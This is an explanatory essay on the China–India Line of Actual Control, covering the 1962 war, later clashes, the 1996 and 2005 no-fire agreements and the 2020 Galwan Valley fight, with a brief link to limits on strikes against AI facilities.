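# The 2020 Galwan clash, the no-firearms rules on the China–India border, and limits on strikes against AI facilities

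## Why do Indian and Chinese soldiers keep meeting on an unmarked line?

The Line of Actual Control (LAC) is the de facto border between India and China in the Himalayas. The two countries have never jointly marked it on the ground, and they disagree about its course in a dozen or more places. They even disagree about its length, which India puts at 3,488 kilometres and China at about 2,000, according to International Crisis Group's *Thin Ice in the Himalayas* (2023). Each army patrols up to where it thinks the line is, so the patrols run into each other. In June 2020, soldiers killed one another with clubs and stones during a confrontation in the Galwan Valley. Written agreements barred both armies from opening fire near the line, and neither did.

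### Two claims and a war

The dispute is mostly about two tracts of mountain at opposite ends of the border. Aksai Chin, in the west, is a plateau of about 38,000 square kilometres that China holds and India claims as part of Ladakh. Hardly anyone lives there, but China's G219 highway crosses it and links Xinjiang with Tibet. In the east, India holds the state of Arunachal Pradesh, and China claims most of it as "South Tibet", or Zangnan. *Can India and China finally resolve their Himalayan border dispute?* (Straits Times, 2026) puts the eastern claim at about 84,000 square kilometres, while International Crisis Group puts it at 90,000.

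India's claim in the east rests on the McMahon Line, which British and Tibetan representatives agreed on at Simla in 1914. China rejects the line, arguing that Tibet had no sovereign power to sign. India's claim in the west had weaker support. The border there was marked "boundary undefined" on India's official map of 1950, and India did not publish maps showing Aksai Chin inside a firm Indian border until 1954. By then China was moving into Aksai Chin, and it finished a road across the plateau in 1957.

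In 1960 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, in effect suggested a swap in which China would accept Indian control in the east if India accepted Chinese control in the west. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, refused. Relations were already bad, because India had given asylum to the Dalai Lama after the Tibetan uprising of 1959 and Beijing suspected Indian designs on Tibet. From late 1961, under what it called the forward policy, India set up small posts on ground that neither army occupied. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, at first told its soldiers to withdraw when Indians challenged them. From February 1962 it ordered them to stand their ground without firing, and by July it allowed them to fire in self-defence in an emergency.

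On 20 October 1962 the PLA attacked at both ends of the border and wiped out the new Indian posts within days. China offered a mutual pull-back, India declined, and a second offensive in mid-November broke the Indian defences in the east. On 21 November China unilaterally declared a ceasefire. It withdrew behind the McMahon Line in the east but kept Aksai Chin. India lost 1,383 soldiers killed, 1,696 missing and nearly 4,000 captured. China recorded 722 deaths among its own troops.

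### Two dates for one line

Zhou used the phrase "line of actual control" before the 1962 war, in a letter to Nehru of 7 November 1959. In 1962 he said that Chinese troops would withdraw to 20 kilometres behind the line as it had stood on the date of that letter. Nobody could check such a withdrawal, because the Chinese map of the line was not to scale and came without a detailed description, as the former Indian foreign secretary Vijay Gokhale points out in *Stabilizing the Border* (2023). Nehru complained that China had advanced 40 or 60 kilometres by force and was now offering to go back 20. India held that any such line should follow the positions of 8 September 1962, before the Chinese attack.

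The choice of date matters most in the west. Joshi, an Indian analyst of the border, quotes an account in which the 1962 fighting pushed the Chinese positions westward, to roughly where the LAC runs today. In the east, the two versions of the line mostly coincide along the crest of the mountains, but McMahon's map is imprecise because he drew his line with a thick nib, and in some places the ink covers five kilometres of ground.

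India did not accept the idea of an LAC until 1993, when the two governments signed their first agreement on keeping the peace along it. Shivshankar Menon, who negotiated the agreement for India, describes the talks in *Pacifying the Border* (Brookings, 2016). China wanted the text to name the line of 1959. India wanted no date, so that the agreement would protect the line as it stood on the day of signing, and India got roughly that. Menon concedes that this had an unintended side effect, because both armies have a reason to edge forward if the line is wherever they are.

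The two governments tried to clarify the line by comparing maps. They exchanged maps of the middle sector, the least contested part, around 2000, but the process broke down over the western sector. Each side expected its map to become an opening bid, so each had an incentive to exaggerate. When the Chinese officials saw India's map, they refused to go on, arguing that a line fixed in this way would become the boundary. The work stopped in 2002 by Menon's account and in the spring of 2003 by Gokhale's, and it has not resumed on those terms. Surveyors alone cannot resolve the vagueness of the LAC, because drawing it would require each government to give up ground on paper that it still hopes to win in a settlement.

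### One valley, two patrol limits

Neither army patrolled the border much until the mid-1970s, more than a decade after the war. By then the PLA had built roads on the Tibetan plateau and was coming closer to the border in some places. In 1976 the Indian cabinet set up a committee, the China Study Group, to recommend patrol limits, which are the farthest points Indian soldiers should reach before turning back.

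In a hypothetical valley 20 kilometres long, India has a post at the western end (kilometre 0) and China has one at the eastern end (kilometre 20). India believes that the LAC crosses the valley at kilometre 14, and China believes that it crosses at kilometre 6, so both claim the eight kilometres in between. Each army's patrols turn back two kilometres short of its own line, the Indians at kilometre 12 and the Chinese at kilometre 8, so both armies patrol the stretch from 8 to 12. If two patrols meet at kilometre 10, each is four kilometres inside its own country according to its own map. Both have followed their orders, and each will report that the other intruded.

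Such a meeting, at close range in an area that both countries claim, is called a face-off. *Confused about the India-China conflict in Ladakh?* (Shah, 2020) uses a similar diagram to explain why newspaper reports of "intrusions" often contradict one another. Soldiers routinely walk into the disputed area and leave again, but if they put up tents there, they are trying to change who controls it.

Pangong Tso, a long lake in Ladakh, resembles the imaginary valley. Rock spurs run down to its northern shore, and soldiers call them fingers and number them. India places the LAC at Finger 8 and China places it at Finger 2, according to the Indian news site Firstpost. The face-offs happened in a narrower band, between Finger 4 and Finger 8, a source told The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. They first turned physical in August 2017, and in the second half of 2019 the Chinese began objecting to any Indian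 patrol east of Finger 4.

Both armies keep sending patrols to disputed areas because patrolling is how each government maintains its claim. Retired Lieutenant General Deependra Singh Hooda told International Crisis Group that soldiers of both armies would leave cigarette packets, tins or food wrappers at the farthest point they had reached. An army that rarely patrols an area can also lose access to it. In May 1986, India's annual patrol to the Sumdorong Chu valley, near Bhutan, found Chinese troops occupying its patrol point. India moved troops onto the heights above, and the two sides did not agree to withdraw from the valley until 1995, according to an essay in South Asian Voices, an online policy journal.

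Counts of the disputed stretches vary. Menon writes of at least thirteen places where patrol limits overlapped in the early 1990s and about sixteen contested areas by 2016, while the South Asian Voices essay has the number growing from eight in 1995 to twenty. Some of that growth may only reflect who was counting. Face-offs did become more frequent, but Indian accounts differ on why. Gokhale blames a Chinese shift after 2007–08 towards more forward patrol positions. Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, says in the Brookings chapter that Indian soldiers had become the more frequent visitors in almost all of the contested areas. His claim is more credible because it is awkward for an Indian official to admit. Both accounts can be true, since both countries were building roads, which let soldiers routinely patrol places they had once visited yearly.

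### The dead of 1967 and 1975

Soldiers on this border have sometimes fired on each other. The worst fighting after 1962 came in 1967 at two passes between Tibet and Sikkim, then an Indian protectorate. Swaran Singh, India's defence minister, gave the Indian version in the Parliament of India's *Written Answers* (1967). On 11 September, Indian soldiers were strengthening a barbed-wire fence at Nathu La when an altercation broke out. Chinese troops opened fire with small arms and then artillery, the Indians fired back, and the exchange lasted until 14 September.

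The clash at Cho La on 1 October started smaller. Chinese soldiers disputed an Indian position, and in the scuffle that followed a Chinese soldier bayoneted an Indian, and the Indian sentry bayoneted two Chinese soldiers. The Chinese side then opened fire with machine guns, recoilless guns and mortars. The shooting stopped at 4:15 that afternoon. The fighting had escalated from a scuffle to mortar fire, apparently within a day.

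India had 88 soldiers killed and 163 wounded at the two passes. Singh estimated Chinese losses at about 340, counting killed and wounded together. Later accounts have inflated his figure; The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, mentions estimates of 400 Chinese dead.

Chinese soldiers fired on an Indian patrol on 20 October 1975, although many accounts treat 1967 as the last time anyone fired a shot on the border before 2020. They killed four men of the Assam Rifles, a paramilitary force, near Tulung La, a remote pass in Arunachal Pradesh. India's foreign ministry said in a statement, reproduced in Arpi (2025), that about forty Chinese had ambushed the patrol well inside Indian territory. Beijing replied that the Indians had crossed the LAC and fired on a Chinese post, and that its soldiers had acted in self-defence.

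Indian diplomats still disagree about whether the deaths were an accident. Menon describes them as one, but Nirupama Rao, a former ambassador to China, told The Hindu that it was "an ambush, plain and simple". The details in an American diplomatic cable of the time support Rao's view. According to the cable, the Chinese built stone walls on the Indian side of the pass and fired several hundred rounds from behind them. But this account came from an Indian military intelligence officer, so the cable is not independent evidence.

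After Tulung La, no soldier died in a clash on the border for almost 45 years. The confrontations of the 2010s were large and slow, and they ended in negotiation:

- In April 2013 about fifty PLA soldiers pitched tents on the Depsang plains in Ladakh, 19 kilometres inside India's version of the line, and stayed for some three weeks, until India agreed to take down observation posts at Chumar, farther south.
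- In September 2014 several hundred PLA soldiers with road-building machinery camped at Chumar itself, just before President Xi Jinping visited India, and India sent in a brigade of 3,000 before both sides withdrew at the end of the month.
- In 2017 Indian troops moved onto the Doklam plateau, which China and Bhutan both claim, to stop the Chinese from building a road, and the two armies faced each other there for 73 days, at times in human chains.

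Mehta (2023), in *Impasse at the LAC*, a study of the standoffs of 2013 to 2015, found that the two governments never published the terms on which they disengaged. The bargaining worked in that nobody died, but outsiders can't tell what each side gave up. Mehta judges that the underlying disputes remained unchanged.

### Two nuclear powers

Both countries have nuclear weapons. China first tested one in 1964 (Union of Concerned Scientists, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*). India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in May 1998. Neither country had the bomb during the 1962 war, and only China had it during the 1967 clashes. From India's 1998 tests until 2020, when both were openly nuclear-armed, their soldiers had standoffs and fistfights at the border, but none died in combat.

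Each government also pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, but neither pledge covers rifles, artillery or clubs. China repeated in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) that its pledge holds "at any time and under any circumstances". *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) also notes a large and barely explained build-up of Chinese forces. India announced its policy after its 1998 nuclear tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). Its published doctrine allows nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere (Prime Minister's Office, 2003). The only exception is that India reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, as *India sets up Strategic Forces Command* (Joseph, 2003) reported.

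People who study limited attacks between nuclear powers are interested in this border because Indian and Chinese soldiers have fought and killed each other there while both states left most of their weapons unused. Some of them now ask whether rivals could keep similar limits on attacks against AI facilities, meaning the data centres, chips, and power and cooling systems needed to train and run advanced AI.

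## What do the 1996 and 2005 agreements forbid?

India and China have signed four main agreements on how their soldiers should behave along the LAC, in 1993, 1996, 2005 and 2013. The ban on opening fire comes from the agreement of 29 November 1996 (the 1996 Agreement), and the instructions for patrols that meet come from a protocol of 11 April 2005 (the 2005 Protocol). Soldiers may carry guns at the LAC, but they may not open fire near it, and in a face-off they may not use force of any kind, including punching and throwing stones. Press accounts often wrongly describe these rules as a ban on firearms.

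The 1993 agreement is the most general of the four. Its text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Maintenance of Peace and Tranquillity Along the Line of Actual Control*, commits the two governments not to use or threaten force against each other "by any means". It has no clause about firearms. Soldiers who cross the LAC must go back as soon as the other side cautions them, but this rule helps little because the two armies disagree about where the line runs. The negotiators left troop ceilings, limits on exercises and methods of verification to later talks.

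### The two-kilometre ban

The two governments signed the 1996 Agreement in New Delhi during a visit by President Jiang Zemin, the first by a Chinese head of state. They exchanged instruments of ratification the following August, which brought it into force. Commentators in both countries called it their first "No War" pact, according to Singh, in *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China*, which reprints the full text. (This Swaran Singh is a scholar, not the defence minister of 1967.)

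Article VI deals with "dangerous military activities". Its first paragraph, VI(1), forbids either side to open fire, carry out blasting, hunt with guns or explosives, use hazardous chemicals or cause "biodegradation" within two kilometres of the LAC. The only exception is for routine firing on small-arms ranges. The agreement does not define "biodegradation".

The rest of the article fills in cases that were likely to come up on a border where both countries were building roads and training troops:

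- Under VI(2), a government that needs to blast rock for development work inside the two kilometres must tell the other side, preferably five days ahead.
- Under VI(3), troops who exercise with live ammunition near the line must make sure that no bullet or missile lands on the other side by accident.
- Under VI(4), soldiers who come face to face must exercise self-restraint and avoid escalation, and the two sides must consult immediately.

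Article VI(1) applies only to one strip of ground. An artillery crew that shelled the other army from five kilometres back could argue that it had not fired "within" the strip. The crew would still have broken Article I, in which each government promises not to use its forces in the border areas to attack the other. The agreement therefore bans attacks in general and, more specifically, shooting close to the line.

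### Carrying a gun and firing one

The two armies may not fire guns or set off explosives within two kilometres of the LAC, except on training ranges, as South China Morning Post's *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting with fists, sticks and rocks?* correctly reports. Neither agreement restricts what a soldier may carry, but it is a common mistake to say that firearms are banned. South Asia Monitor's *Galwan’s Lesson For India*, for example, refers to a "prohibition on firearms" after 1996.

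The difference became a political issue in India in June 2020, when the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi asked why the government had sent soldiers "unarmed" to their deaths at Galwan. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, answered on 18 June that troops on border duty always carry arms, especially when they leave a post, and that those at Galwan had done so. Rediff's *Border troops always carry arms, clarifies Jaishankar* (2020) quotes his explanation of why they had not fired: "Long-standing practice (as per 1996 & 2005 agreements) not to use firearms during faceoffs." Kapil Sibal, a politician in Gandhi's party, attacked this answer but agreed, in a tweet reported by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, that neither agreement prevents soldiers from carrying weapons.

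Soldiers' practice was stricter than the treaty and less uniform than Jaishankar's statement implies. *India changes rules of engagement at LAC after Galwan Valley clash*, an article on the Indian news site ThePrint, cites sources who said that not everyone on patrol carried a loaded firearm. Jaishankar and these sources could both be right, because a soldier with an unloaded rifle is still carrying arms. The army also had its own standing order, which retired Lieutenant General Vinod Bhatia, a former head of India's military operations, quoted in an article of 25 June 2020: "Use of weapons will not be resorted to during normal Faceoffs." As Bhatia (2020) quotes it, the order has no two-kilometre limit and applies wherever patrols meet.

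The no-fire rule combines the written ban on opening fire within two kilometres of the LAC with the armies' practice of not using firearms in face-offs. ThePrint's report connects the two loosely, saying the practice "draws its inspiration" from the 1996 text, which seems about right. A government could change the practice by changing its orders, without amending the treaty.

### Tanks, exercises and aircraft

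Most of the 1996 Agreement is about forces larger than patrols. In Article III, the two governments agree to limit the troops and heavy weapons they keep near the LAC, including tanks, infantry combat vehicles, guns of 75 millimetres or more, mortars of 120 millimetres or more, and surface-to-surface and surface-to-air missiles. But the article sets no numerical limits. The two sides still had to agree on the zones where limits would apply, and they were to set the ceilings after exchanging data on their forces.

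The two sides could also argue at length over how to set the ceilings. The negotiators were to give "due consideration" to terrain, roads and the time each army needs to move troops in or out. An army with poor roads can argue that it needs more soldiers permanently in place because its reinforcements will arrive late, and its rival can reply that equal security means equal numbers.

Article IV limits military exercises by size. Both sides should avoid exercises of more than one division, about 15,000 troops, close to the LAC. If one side holds such an exercise anyway, the main force must not point towards the other country. For any exercise larger than a brigade, about 5,000 troops, the side holding it must notify the other of its type, size, planned duration and participating units. It must also report within five days that the exercise has ended and the troops have left. The 2005 Protocol,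 *Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence Building Measures in the Military Field*, added a requirement to give notice 15 days in advance through flag meetings, at which officers of the two armies meet at fixed points on the border.

According to Joshi, China amassed some 50,000 troops in the area in 2020 without the notice that the 1996 Agreement requires. The complaint is reasonable, but the duty to notify in Article IV applies to exercises, so a government that moves an army up to the border and never calls it an exercise can claim that the article does not apply. Article III, where a cap on the deployment would belong, does not set one. India could still rely on Article I, which forbids military activities that threaten the other side, though it is much harder to decide whether a deployment is a threat than whether it exceeds 5,000 troops.

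Article V, on aircraft, contains the most precise rules in the agreement. Combat aircraft, which include reconnaissance planes, military trainers and armed helicopters as well as fighters and bombers, may not fly within ten kilometres of the LAC. A side that needs to fly them closer must first tell the other how many aircraft it will send, of what type, at what height, where, when and for how long, normally no more than ten days. Unarmed transport planes and helicopters may fly up to the line. No military aircraft may cross it without permission.

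### Four instructions for a face-off

The 1996 Agreement told soldiers in a face-off to restrain themselves but not how. Article IV of the 2005 Protocol gives them a procedure:

1. Both patrols stop what they are doing, advance no further and return to their bases at the same time.
2. Both then inform their headquarters and, if necessary, the two sides consult through border meetings or diplomatic channels.
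3. Neither side uses force or threatens to use it at any point in the face-off.
4. Both treat each other with courtesy and avoid provocation, and neither puts up marks or signs on the spot.

The first instruction improves on the 1993 agreement, which required the trespasser to go back. On an unmarked line, that rule only starts an argument about who is trespassing. Under the Protocol, both patrols go home and neither concedes anything by doing so, so they can leave the argument to their governments. The ban on marks has a similar purpose. An army could later use a painted rock or a flag as evidence that it controlled the place, which would give the other patrol a reason to stay and remove it.

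The third instruction is broader than VI(1) because it has no two-kilometre limit and applies regardless of the weapon. A soldier who swings a club has used force, and one who aims a rifle has arguably threatened it, although neither has opened fire. The brawls of the 2010s therefore breached the Protocol, even when no one fired a shot.

The procedure suits two patrols that are passing through. It is less useful when one side sets up a camp, as the PLA did at Depsang in April 2013. An army that wants to hold the ground will not obey an instruction to return to base, and if the other army withdraws alone, it loses the ground. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Mehta calls the camp a violation of Article II of the 1996 Agreement, which forbids activities that overstep the LAC. This is correct if the LAC runs where India says it does.

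Six months later, on 23 October 2013, the two governments signed the Border Defence Cooperation Agreement. Article VI, its main addition for patrols, forbids soldiers to follow or tail the other side's patrols where the two countries disagree about the line. The other provisions, which Kumar summarises in *India-China Border Agreements*, include regular meetings between officers, telephone links at points along the border and a possible hotline between the two military headquarters. The preamble, reprinted in the Indian Defence Review, cites the agreements of 1996 and 2005, so the new text adds to them rather than replacing them. The ban on tailing addresses an earlier stage than the Protocol does, since a patrol is less likely to end up in a face-off if nobody follows it.

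Kumar observes that nearly all of these agreements followed serious tension on the border. Each one repeats earlier promises and adds a procedure for whatever had recently gone wrong. Jaishankar listed the agreements in a statement to the Parliament of India in December 2024 to show how elaborate the two countries' efforts had been before 2020. But making the same promise four times can also suggest that the earlier promises weren't working.

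### The other agreement of 11 April 2005

On the day they signed the Protocol, India and China also signed an agreement on "political parameters and guiding principles" for settling the boundary question, and writers often confuse the two documents. In the agreement's eleven articles, the governments describe what an eventual settlement should look like. They would make "meaningful and mutually acceptable adjustments" to their positions and settle the whole boundary as a package, and the new border would follow natural features that are easy to identify. They also agreed not to let the dispute damage the rest of their relationship.

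None of that covers how a patrol should act on a ridge. When Indian officials cite "the 2005 agreement" to explain why soldiers hold their fire, they mean the Protocol. Firstpost's *Galwan Valley face-off* (2020), an article meant to explain what the agreements contain, quotes as "the 2005 agreement" a sentence that is not in the Protocol and apparently comes from the political agreement. It leaves out the Protocol's four instructions, including the clause that most plainly forbade what happened at Galwan.

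### No line, no inspectors, no penalties

All the distances in the 1996 Agreement are measured from the LAC, but the two countries have no common map of it. In Article X, they recognised that some provisions could not fully take effect until they shared an understanding of where the line runs, and they agreed to exchange maps of the whole line "as soon as possible". That exchange collapsed in 2002 or 2003. Article X also provides for interim arrangements until the clarification is complete. The 2005 Protocol can be seen as one of them, since its procedure works without a map.

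In the imaginary valley described earlier, India puts the LAC at kilometre 14 and China puts it at kilometre 6. The ban on opening fire therefore covers kilometres 12 to 16 on India's map and kilometres 4 to 8 on China's. Patrols are most likely to meet in the middle, at kilometre 10, which is outside both strips, so VI(1) read literally does not apply to them there. Soldiers have sensibly not read it that way. A shot at kilometre 10 would also break the Protocol's ban on force in a face-off, which applies wherever the patrols are. Where the disputed strip is wide, the Protocol and the armies' practice are the main restraints on opening fire, and the two-kilometre rule adds very little.

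Neither the 1996 Agreement nor the 2005 Protocol provides for inspectors, observers or a joint commission to establish who did what. The 1993 agreement had left "effective verification measures" for the two sides to work out later. Under Article IX of the 1996 Agreement, a government that doubts the other's compliance has the right to ask for clarification through diplomatic channels. The Protocol's rules on aircraft come closest to providing for an investigation. A side that believes a military plane has entered its airspace can call for a flag meeting within 48 hours, and the accused side must then investigate its own conduct and report back within four weeks.

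Neither text sets a penalty for violations. Under Article XII, either side may end the 1996 Agreement by giving six months' written notice, and the 2005 Protocol would automatically lapse with it. This would remove both the ban on opening fire and the procedure for face-offs. The general promise not to use force would formally remain, because it is in the 1993 agreement, which has no exit clause.

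The texts also don't mention clubs, stones, spiked rods or any other hand weapon. Firstpost commented that the drafters of 1996 obviously did not foresee soldiers using blunt force to kill. This is true of the specific wording, which singles out the gun as the only weapon not to be used near the line. Clubs are still covered by a ban on force "by any means", but it is harder to tell when a soldier has broken that ban. Soldiers on both sides know when someone has fired a shot, but a shove can turn into a beating without any clear moment when restraint ended.

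### Does the ban cover combat?

Jaishankar's statement set off a second argument, about whether VI(1) applies once soldiers are fighting for their lives. Within days of the clash, H.S. Panag, a retired lieutenant general who had headed the Indian army's Northern Command, argued that it does not. He wrote in ThePrint that the 1996 Agreement is for policing the border in normal times, and that India was by then facing a military operation. In his view, a commander whose soldiers or territory are under threat may use every weapon he has, including artillery. Later that year, in ThePrint's *The truth of Galwan must come out*, he repeated that nothing in the 1996 Agreement or the later protocols bars the use of firearms in self-defence or to protect territory.

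Bhatia reached a similar legal conclusion. He stressed the word "normal" in the army's standing order and argued that Galwan was not a normal face-off, so the officers there had the option to open fire. He added that any soldier may always fire in self-defence. But while Panag blamed the military hierarchy for the soldiers' restraint, Bhatia asked the public to respect the decision of the men on the spot. A third retired lieutenant general, S.L. Narasimhan, was more worried about the agreements themselves. If the troops had opened fire, he said in Rediff's *It could have moved from the use of small arms to artillery fire* (2020), all the earlier protocols "would have broken". That forecast could be correct even if the first shot had been lawful.

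The wording of Article VI gives some support to both readings. It bans opening fire in the same sentence as hunting and blasting, which suggests the drafters were thinking of accidents and false alarms on a quiet border. But the article's fourth paragraph is about face-offs, so they also had confrontations in mind. They wrote one exception into the ban, for firing ranges, and could have written another for combat if they had wanted one.

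Panag's stronger argument is the one from self-defence. Sibal, an opposition politician, made the same point. Jaishankar did not contradict it, because he had described a practice and never claimed that the agreements require soldiers to let themselves be killed. States do not normally give up the right of self-defence by leaving it out of a border agreement.

The other half, a right to shoot to protect territory, is much harder to accept. If either army could open fire to defend ground that both claim, the ban would permit shooting in almost any face-off, which is the situation it was meant to keep peaceful.

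The people in this argument were all Indian, and neither agreement names a court or panel that could settle it for both countries. Each army's rules of engagement therefore determine when its soldiers may use which kinds of force. India revised its rules after Galwan. Rediff's *Indian Army Has Free Hand To Deal With China* (2026) reports that troops in a direct confrontation may now open fire if their lives are under threat, but that local commanders otherwise still follow the protocols from the 1990s. If Bhatia is right about the old orders, the soldiers at Galwan already had that permission.

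## What happened in the Galwan Valley on 15 June 2020?

On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought for up to six hours with clubs, stones and iron rods in the Galwan Valley, in eastern Ladakh. Twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died, and nobody fired a shot. Nine days earlier, senior commanders had agreed to pull their troops back. Each government says the other's soldiers crossed the Line of Actual Control (LAC) and attacked first, and neither has published evidence that settles the matter.

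### The build-up and the brawls of May

In April 2020, China diverted troops from an exercise in Tibet to the border, and they then moved towards the LAC in eastern Ladakh, according to *Negotiating the India-China Standoff* (Chadha, 2024). India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that India had noticed the build-up since April (*Text of Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh's Statement in Lok Sabha*, 2020). In a June briefing, the foreign ministry had dated it only from early May (*Portion of the Transcript on the India-China Border Issue*, Embassy of India, Dublin, 2020). If the earlier date is right, India had some weeks' warning. How the Chinese troops then got so far forward is still an awkward question in India. A 2026 row over the memoir of General M. M. Naravane, the army chief in 2020, reopened it, The Wire reported.

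The first brawl broke out on 5 May on the north shore of Pangong Tso. Soldiers ignored each other's verbal warnings, started yelling, and then fought with stones and fists, Taiwan News reported. Indian media reported that about 72 Indians were injured. On 10 May scores of soldiers fought at Naku La in Sikkim, far to the east, where four Indians and seven Chinese were injured. The Indian army treated that fight as routine, and its Eastern Command said local talks had resolved it.

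India and China each said the other had blocked its patrols in the Galwan Valley in early May 2020. Singh told parliament that Chinese troops had obstructed India's normal patrolling there, which led to a face-off. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that Indian soldiers had crossed the LAC before dawn on 6 May and put up fortifications and barricades, which stopped Chinese patrols (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 19, 2020*). Singh also said that in mid-May Chinese troops tried to cross the LAC elsewhere, at Kongka La, Gogra and the north bank of Pangong Tso.

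China's main complaint was about Indian construction. India had built an all-weather military road through this part of Ladakh to its northern outposts, and in May it was working on a branch into the Galwan Valley. Zhao said India had been building roads and bridges "at the LAC" since April and had ignored repeated protests. India does not deny the construction but says it was all on its own side of the LAC.

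One of the bridges was a temporary footbridge over a stream of the Galwan river. Klan (2022), an Australian journalist writing in his own outlet, The Klaxon, reported that Indian soldiers under Colonel Santosh Babu, commander of the 16th battalion of the Bihar Regiment, put it up on 22 May. By the end of May, Indian reporters were describing 70 to 80 Chinese tents in the valley and about a dozen artillery pieces. Indian troops had camped a few hundred metres from the Chinese.

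Analysts disagree about why China moved forward in 2020. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, thinks it was responding to Indian road-building. Wang Shida, of a Beijing think tank, linked the tension to India's decision in August 2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, the state that then included Ladakh. Ashley Tellis, of the Carnegie Endowment, sees a habit of taking land in small slices. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Conflict on Sino Indian Border* (2020) also points to a longer pattern, since clashes became much more frequent after Xi took power in 2012. Chadha concludes that a primary reason was China's belief that India's border construction served an American plan to contain China, though he interviewed Indian officials and no Chinese ones. The road explains the choice of Galwan well, but it explains less well why Chinese troops also pushed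 forward at Pangong Tso. The broader explanations don't easily account for the timing.

### The commanders' agreement of 6 June

When talks between lower-ranking officers failed to end the face-offs in May, China suggested that the area's senior commanders meet, which they had never done before. On 6 June the head of India's XIV Corps, based in Leh, the capital of Ladakh, met the commander of China's South Xinjiang Military District. According to Chadha, both governments reported that the talks had gone well and that they would settle the situation peacefully.

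India and China later described the agreement differently. India said the commanders had agreed to disengage, with each army pulling back in response to the other, and had promised to respect the LAC, whose course in the valley the two countries dispute. Zhao said on 19 June that India had promised not to cross the mouth of the Galwan river to patrol or build, and that officers on the spot would work out a phased withdrawal. In his *Regular Press Conference on June 24, 2020*, he added that the two sides had agreed to set up observation posts on either side of the river mouth, but that India had later gone back on this and demanded that China dismantle its post.

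The river mouth is the western end of the valley, so on China's version India had agreed to stop patrolling nearly all of it. That would have been a very large concession for an Indian general at a first meeting, especially since, as Chadha explains, the China Study Group decides beforehand how much an Indian corps commander may concede. But the detail about observation posts has some support from India. In January 2021, India gave Babu its second-highest wartime gallantry award. According to the citation, quoted by NDTV (2021), he "was tasked to establish an observation post in face of the enemy". India's statements of June 2020 mention only Chinese structures. The citation does not say where the post was, so it does not show who was on the wrong side of the line.

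For about a week the agreement seemed to be working. Local commanders met regularly to carry it out and made some progress, according to *Phone call between External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar and Foreign Minister* (2020), the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' summary of a call with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. Then the argument over the Chinese structure began.

### The night of 15 to 16 June

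The soldiers fought near what India calls Patrolling Point 14, at about 14,000 feet (4,300 metres). The slopes there are steep, and the river is fast and very cold. The night was almost completely dark, and the temperature was below freezing even in mid-June.

Neither government has published an hour-by-hour record. India's foreign ministry put the violence in "the late-evening and night" of 15 June, in a statement quoted by Scroll.in (2020). The Indian army said only that it had happened "during the de-escalation process", The Wire (2020) reported. From these and later accounts, the order of events seems to have been roughly this:

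1. In the evening Babu led his men to a place where the Chinese had put up tents or some other structure.
2. Chinese officers and soldiers came to meet them, and a fight started.
3. Both sides called for reinforcements, and the Indians' came from a post about three kilometres away. As many as 600 men eventually took part.
4. The fighting ended during the night or early morning, and the two forces separated. Indian soldiers who had lost contact kept walking back to their base for much of Tuesday 16 June.

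Klan gives a far more detailed account, taken from a report by anonymous researchers who relied largely on Chinese social media. In their version, the Chinese commander, Colonel Qi Fabao, had nearly 150 soldiers with him. Instead of talking, he ordered them into formation and attacked, and he was soon surrounded. Two of his men, Major Chen Hongjun and Private Chen Xiangrong, went in to rescue him and died. Qi escaped with a serious head injury. A third soldier, Xiao Siyuan, had been recording the clash, but he put down his camera to join the fight and was fatally wounded.

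Parts of this match what China later announced. Janes' *China reveals four PLA soldiers died in June 2020 border clash* reports that Chinese state media named the same three men among the dead and said that Qi had received an honour. The researchers also say that the Chinese then panicked and fled across the river, where many drowned, but a deleted Chinese document they cite does not describe a retreat. According to this document, the company of Wang Zhuoran, the fourth of the dead, was crossing the river on a "support mission" when men began slipping and the current carried them downstream. That agrees with the official version, in which Wang drowned on his way to help the others.

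Most descriptions of the weapons come from India. Indian officials said the Chinese brought iron rods, batons wrapped in barbed wire and clubs studded with nails, and gave the BBC a photograph of some of these weapons. Babu's citation mentions "lethal and sharp weapons" and heavy stone-throwing from the heights above his position. The researchers Klan quotes, drawing on Chinese sources, say the Chinese used steel pipes, sticks and stones. Indian official accounts include very little about what the Indians used to kill three Chinese soldiers and injure a Chinese colonel.

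The Indian deaths cannot be divided neatly between blows, falls and cold, because these causes overlap and the army never published a breakdown. The army at first announced three deaths: Babu and two of his soldiers, Palani and Ojha. Late on 16 June it said that 17 more men had died after being "critically injured" and exposed to sub-zero temperatures, according to The China Project's *China-India border dispute erupts in melee, with 20 Indian soldiers perishing* (2020). Press reports added that most of the dead had fallen from a ridge or been pushed off it by the Chinese, and searchers recovered some bodies from the river. A man knocked down a slope by a club could have died of cold hours later. India also counted 76 injured survivors, 18 of them seriously hurt.

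The Chinese had taken ten Indians prisoner, including four officers. An officer told The Indian Express that the Indian army established only late on Tuesday that these men were still missing. Indian negotiators raised the matter in tense talks between major generals on Wednesday. The Chinese acknowledged holding the men and returned them on Thursday evening, 18 June. When a reporter asked about the prisoners the next day, Zhao replied that China was holding no Indians "at present", which was true but did not say whether it had held any earlier. V. K. Singh, an Indian minister and former army chief, said that India had also captured and released some Chinese soldiers, but he gave no number and China did not confirm it.

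### Who crossed the line, and who attacked first?

The two governments set out their cases within days of the clash. India's fullest early reply to China was a statement of 20 June, published by the Embassy of India, Berlin (2020).

| Point in dispute | India's account | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the LAC runs | Its position in the valley is historically clear, and China's claim is exaggerated and new | The Galwan Valley lies on the Chinese side |
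| Early May | Chinese troops blocked normal Indian patrols | Indian troops crossed by night and built barricades |
| What led to the fight | China tried to put up structures in breach of the 6 June agreement | Indian troops crossed the LAC again and demolished Chinese tents |
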